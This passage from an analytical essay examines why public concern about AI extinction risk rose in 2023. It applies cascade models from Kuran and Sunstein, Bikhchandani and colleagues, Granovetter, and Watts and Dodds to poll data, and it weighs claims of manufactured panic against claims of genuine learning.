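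The partisan gap also depends on the question. In a Politico survey of 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay, 17 percent of Trump's voters and 17 percent of his opponent's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity*, which reports the results, gives larger differences for milder answers. For example, 26 percent on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17 percent on the right.

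Between mid-September and early October, three pollsters asked Americans about extinction and got very different results. Politico found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 33 percent saw a high risk. Results also differed between two polls that Ipsos ran a few weeks apart. In the earlier one, for Reuters, 39 percent called AI's impact on society negative, while in the ABC poll 57 percent called AI bad for society. Almost everyone in the ABC poll chose either "good" or "bad", but half of the people in the Reuters poll chose neither or did not answer. Wording alone could also account for the apparent 20-point rise from Yahoo's 53 percent in October 2025 to Quinnipiac's 73 percent a year later.

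## What does the order of events imply for cascade explanations?

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 faded, while similar warnings in 2023 drew attention worldwide. Theories of self-reinforcing alarm could explain the difference, because they allow a small change in circumstances to determine whether a warning fades or spreads. But this also lets them fit almost any outcome after the fact. Testing them on 2023 requires working out which event they predict should come first, whether later events should matter more or less, whether interest should build before a peak, and whether concern should rise with attention.

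### Two reasons to repeat an alarm

The term "availability cascade" comes from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), a law journal article. Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two social processes can keep supplying those examples.

In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. The article's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an abandoned chemical dump. If three residents are convinced that the dump causes cancer, a friend of theirs may believe it too because she thinks they can't all be wrong. In a reputational cascade, people speak as if they held the belief because they want approval. A resident who doubts the danger may claim to believe in it so that nobody calls him callous.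 A newcomer who hears only alarm may then become frightened, though she would have felt safe had she known of his doubts.

Doubters also fall silent as the alarm spreads. A sceptical resident hears fewer neighbours voice the same doubts and reads fewer calming editorials, until she wonders whether she has missed something obvious to everyone else.

A cascade usually needs a striking event to set it off and a public ready to respond. Kuran and Sunstein think nuclear power was far more likely than dinner candles to start one in late-twentieth-century America, whatever activists said about candles. They use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades by publicising selected incidents and giving them memorable names. Many, perhaps most, believe what they say, and their campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a real problem that the public has ignored. Calling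 someone an availability entrepreneur therefore leaves open whether the danger is real.

Before 2023, social pressure may have discouraged AI researchers from voicing alarm. Colleagues mocked David Krueger for worrying about extinction. Kuran and Sunstein give a similar example, in which people who privately worry about global warming keep quiet if others treat anyone who stresses it as a fanatic. A campaign that makes it safe to speak then reveals beliefs people already held. Dan Hendrycks described the extinction statement in much this way when he called it a "coming-out". If he was right, many signatures that looked like sudden changes of mind came from people who were already worried and had only begun to say so in public.

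### When it is rational to ignore your own evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a cascade can form without fear or social pressure. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour that costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Each person receives a private hint about its value, which is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

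Suppose people decide in turn whether to back a warning about AI, and each has a hint that is right 60 percent of the time. Ann goes first and has only her own hint, which favours the warning, so she backs it. Ben goes next. If his hint agrees with Ann's choice, he follows it. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. He also backs the warning.

Cara has seen two people back the warning, but her own hint tells her that it is false. Her odds that the warning is true are

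$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.7} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{8}{7}$$

The first fraction is the evidence from Ann's choice. The second is the evidence from Ben's, which is weaker because he may have tossed a coin. If the warning is true, he backs it 80 percent of the time (60 percent because of his hint, plus half of the other 40), and if it is false, 70 percent. The third fraction is Cara's own hint. Odds of 8 to 7 mean a probability of 53 percent, so she backs the warning despite her hint. Dan knows that she would have backed it whatever her hint, so he learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as Cara.

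With hints of this quality, the chance that a cascade has begun is 76 percent after two people and more than 99.9 percent after ten. Under Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, the crowd ends up in the wrong cascade 37 percent of the time. Even when hints are right 75 percent of the time, the crowd ends up in the wrong cascade 19 percent of the time.

In this model, the 350th signature on a statement adds no evidence beyond the first few. Real signatures can also mislead because people sign statements they disagree with. Cara assumes that Ann backs the warning because Ann's evidence favours it, but Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line. A reader who took a thousand names for a thousand independent believers would overlook both that signers may have followed one another and that some may not have believed what they signed.

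The model also assumes that people can't see each other's reasons. If they could, Bikhchandani and colleagues find, a long enough run of contrary hints would reverse the crowd's choice. Bengio and Hinton explained at length why they had changed their minds, so the public could see their reasons. But most people can't assess an argument about digital copies of neural networks, and for them the two men's reputations may have mattered more.

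The order in which people speak affects whether a cascade forms or breaks. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows. Someone trying to spread an innovation should therefore persuade community leaders early, and the organisers of the extinction statement did something similar by first showing it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. If a well-informed person comes late, she may trust her own evidence and break the cascade. Hinton's public warning also fits this pattern. Researchers had dismissed the danger for years, perhaps partly because other researchers did, until one of the most knowledgeable among them said they were wrong. On that reading, the events of spring 2023 broke a cascade of dismissal, and may or may not have started one of alarm.

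Cascades of this kind are also easy to overturn, because they reflect the information of only a few early people, however many have joined since. Even a public signal weaker than one person's hint can overturn them. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where none of 84 farmers grew a hybrid corn in 1945 and 60 percent grew it in 1947. It yielded three times as much as the old corn, but by 1949 only 3 percent grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

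### The same broken window, two different crowds

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the simplest reason not to credit a cascade entirely to its trigger. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

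If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the same person would still break the window, but nobody would join a single rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ by one person's threshold.

Granovetter states the general rule as

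$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 percent have joined now, everyone with a threshold of up to 60 percent will have joined in the next period. The process stops where F(r) = r. An account that names only the window-breaker leaves out F, which decides the result.

Extending the example shows how a release and a warning might work together. Suppose some news lowers everyone's threshold by one in the crowd where the riot failed. Two people will now join a single rioter, and then the rest of the 100 will follow. Without the window-breaker, the same news produces no riot, because those two still need someone else to start. If the news lowers thresholds by two, however, they will start the riot without him.

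GPT-4 could have made scientists and editors slightly more willing to speak of extinction, so that the pause letter succeeded where earlier warnings had failed. It could have made some of them willing to do so without prompting. Or ChatGPT and Bing could have already lowered their thresholds for speaking during the winter, in which case GPT-4 may have changed little. Nobody measured these thresholds beforehand, so we can't tell which of these happened.

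### Do influential people start larger cascades?

The prominence of Hinton and the company heads suggests that cascades depend on who starts them. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) tested a version of that idea in computer simulations. The simulations gave each simulated person a set of contacts, activated one person and counted how many others followed. The paper called the 10 percent who influenced the most people "influentials".

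In their basic model, people join on average once 18 percent of those who influence them have joined. At exactly that threshold, someone with five such contacts needs only one of them to join, but someone with six needs two. A cascade therefore dies out if people have too many contacts, because one convert is too small a share of them. It also dies out if people have too few, because there aren't enough connections for it to spread. Almost anyone can start a large cascade if the number of contacts is between these extremes, and nobody can otherwise.

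Influentials helped only modestly in most cases. When the average person influenced three others, influentials reached about six but started cascades that were barely larger. Watts and Dodds then allowed a few people to be far more influential, with the strongest reaching 119 others. Where conditions only just allowed a cascade, these influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size. But large cascades became harder to sustain overall, because the easily persuaded people who pass an idea on had less influence.

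These results do not settle the question for 2023, because Watts and Dodds studied personal contact and excluded columnists, media personalities and heads of organisations. Hinton reached millions of readers through newspapers, not 119 acquaintances. The simulations are more relevant to what those readers did next. If they had passed the story on eagerly, an unknown professor might have been enough to start a cascade, and if nobody had cared, even Hinton could not have started one. His fame would have mattered most if the public was only just ready to be alarmed.

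### Four accounts of 2023

The models suggest four accounts of the spring, and the table below compares their predictions with the evidence:

- **Release as trigger.** GPT-4 frightened people, and their alarm fed on itself.
- **Endorsement as trigger.** The pause letter or Hinton's departure started the alarm.
- **Release, then redirection.** Products made people curious about AI, and the endorsements turned some of that curiosity towards danger.
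- **Ready system.** By early 2023 the press and public were so primed that almost any event would have done. Alarm should have appeared before the famous events, and the size of each reaction should have had little to do with who or what caused it.

If a single event starts a cascade, later events should also have less effect, since many people have already joined. In all four accounts, concern should rise with attention, though the timing differs between accounts, because an availability cascade requires people to find the danger more plausible.

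| Account | What comes first | Later events | Before the peak | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as trigger | Danger stories climb from 14 March (untested) | Each adds less (failed) | Little growth before GPT-4 (failed for AI coverage) | Rises before the letter (untested) |
| Endorsement as trigger | Danger stories jump with the letter or with Hinton (untested) | Each adds less (failed for the letter, untested for Hinton) | Little growth in danger stories (untested) | Rises after the endorsement (untested for the letter, failed for Hinton) |
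| Release, then redirection | Attention to AI rises before attention to danger (met) | Endorsements raise attention to danger more than to AI (met in early May) | AI builds gradually (met), danger jumps (untested) | Rises mainly with the endorsements (untested in March, failed in May) |
| Ready system | Alarm appears before the famous events (met) | Size of reaction unrelated to the speaker or event (failed for Hinton) | Gradual build-up (met for AI coverage, untested for danger) | Rises before GPT-4 (met) |

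Several of these verdicts rest on little evidence. GPT-4 and the letter both fail on later events because the biggest spike in engagement NewsWhip had recorded by 1 June followed Hinton's departure, 48 days after GPT-4. But a cascade that is still growing can produce its largest jump late, so this failure is the least certain. "Met in early May" refers to the surge in articles about regulation and security while views of Wikipedia's ChatGPT article were falling, and the White House meeting alone could have caused that surge.

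The failures on concern come from support for a pause and from everyday worry, which barely moved between April and June. Nobody asked a large sample a suitable question both just before and just after the letter, so many cells for March are marked "untested".

The ready-system account fits the evidence well partly because it predicts so little. Fear had already risen by January, and newspapers ran stories about dangerous AI before the letter, but redirection is compatible with both facts. Unless readiness rules something out, it is only a label for events that succeeded. The nearest thing to a test is that Hinton's similar warning in March drew less engagement than his departure did in May. If any event would have drawn that attention, the March warning should have too. A defender could reply that the public became ready in April, but without a separate measure of readiness, the same reply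 would explain away any failure.

Attention to AI danger may also have risen without any cascade. Each event could have drawn readers on its own, with interest fading until the next one. The shape of the peaks in attention might distinguish a run of separate shocks from a self-sustaining conversation, but no published analysis seems to have applied that test to the events of 2023.

A cascade could also have run through a smaller group than the general public. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which spread within a profession or a circle of activists without affecting other people. If scientists, editors and politicians alarmed one another in May 2023, coverage would have risen while national polls stayed flat. This fits the mismatch between attention and concern in May better than a cascade through the whole public. Testing it would require surveys that asked those groups the same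 questions before and after the letter.

### Panic or learning?

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks that campaigners and journalists manufactured the alarm, and she was making that case before Hinton left Google. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, a post of 26 April, Weiss-Blatt (2023) argued that the presentation "The AI Dilemma" frightened people with monstrous AI and dubious survey figures and distracted them from real issues. *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which she published in Techdirt twelve days earlier, argued that talk of AI's terrible power helped OpenAI attract staff and investors. She was harsher on people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing that the panic itself was their product.

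Money is central to her version. According to Techdirt's *2023*, her review of that year, organisations linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. She writes that Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds and the foundation Open Philanthropy over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's. Those two organisations issued the year's two open letters. Techdirt's *2024* calls the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

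Other critics focus on who took part. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that reporters rarely explain how far effective altruists and the related rationalist community shaped the debate. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* points out that three prominent critics of social media, including Yuval Noah Harari, signed the pause letter. Weiss-Blatt (2026) was still making this criticism three years later, objecting in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* to a film that treated the views of Yudkowsky and a pioneering computer scientist as though they deserved equal weight.

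This is a good description of availability entrepreneurs, and much of it is undisputed. Campaigners organised both letters and wanted attention. But funders had been giving an average of roughly 50 million dollars a year since 2014, and the coverage came in 2023. Funding can explain who had a letter ready and a list of scientists to email, but not why the press listened that spring, unless something else had changed.

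Weiss-Blatt's own review puts the turning point in February 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer said the column was one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. Weiss-Blatt says news outlets then competed to make ever more outlandish claims. Her chronology therefore starts with a product and a journalist, and the campaigners join in later. That order fits redirection, or a ready system, better than the idea that funders created the alarm.

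The opposing view is that people had learned something. A commenter on the Techdirt review argued that the leading worriers had been making the same case for more than a decade and that AI had changed, since nobody needed Senate hearings about Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft's old office software. The commenter also cited Hinton's departure as evidence that the warnings were not a money-making scheme. Bengio's reassessment is stronger evidence that people had learned something, because he brought his forecasts forward by decades after seeing what the new systems could do.

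The two versions differ on whether the new believers got their information from GPT-4 and experts who had judged it for themselves, or from the number of people repeating the alarm. Whether the people raising the alarm were sincere doesn't settle this. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* suggests that warning of doom is good publicity for people such as Musk, but acknowledges that they might believe it. Whether the believers were reasonable doesn't settle it either, since Cara acted reasonably and still passed on a belief that rested on almost no evidence.

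Timing could help to distinguish a cascade from independent learning. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a cascade needs people who differ in how readily they respond. If everyone responded alike, they would all adjust to new information at the same moment, and no chain would form. Dated records of when each expert changed his or her mind would therefore be useful. A cluster of changes soon after GPT-4's release, among people who had not yet heard each other's views, would suggest learning, while a sequence in which each convert knew of the previous one would suggest a cascade. However, learning can also be staggered, because some people tried the model weeks after others did.

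People's stated reasons can help distinguish independent learning from imitation, because imitators should cite one another rather than different pieces of evidence. Bengio and Hinton mostly gave different reasons, which looks like independent learning. But both are unusually expert, so their reasons are weak evidence of why a newspaper reader became worried.

If social pressure led experts to exaggerate their concern, they should have sounded more alarmed in public than in anonymous surveys, and Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls for this reason. Evidence from before 2023 suggests the opposite. Many experts took the danger seriously in the survey that Ezra Klein cited, at a time when some scientists hesitated to mention it in public. It is unknown whether this pattern reversed after May 2023.

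In an advanced cascade, sceptics should also have fallen silent, but in 2023 they were easy to find. Andrew Ng and Emily Bender attacked the pause letter on the day it reached the press, and Weiss-Blatt was writing about panic within three weeks. Visible dissent matters because, in the conformity experiments that Kuran and Sunstein cite, a single dissenter was enough for most people to say what they saw. Counting the share of extinction stories that quoted a sceptic, week by week from March to June, would show whether dissent was fading from the news or was still present but outweighed by a more prominent message.

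The duration of the alarm is harder to interpret. Searches about extinction fell back within months, as one would expect of a fad, but Pew's measure of general concern has stayed high. Concern about AI ending the human race dipped in late 2024 and then recovered. Slight contrary news should be enough to collapse a belief created by a cascade, while a belief based on evidence should change only in response to evidence of similar weight. Nobody has matched the 2024 dip to any news, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

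Comparisons between countries might help, because GPT-4 came out everywhere at roughly the same time while campaigners were much more active in some places than in others. Concern should have risen by similar amounts wherever people had access to the model if they were learning from it, but more where campaigners were more active if campaigns were producing the alarm. The online news database that Allaham and colleagues used covers many countries day by day, so a researcher could compare coverage this way, though not opinion. National differences in how people see technology would complicate the comparison. Kuran and Sunstein note, for example, that the French widely accept nuclear power while many Americans fear it.

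OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-4 might have provided the cleanest test. Developers applied for access in March 2023 and received it at different times. If the company admitted them in an order unrelated to their opinions, a survey in April could have compared those who had used the model with those still waiting, all of whom had seen the same headlines. Greater worry among the users would have suggested that they had learned from using it, while equal worry would have pointed to the news coverage or to fears that both groups held before GPT-4 came out.
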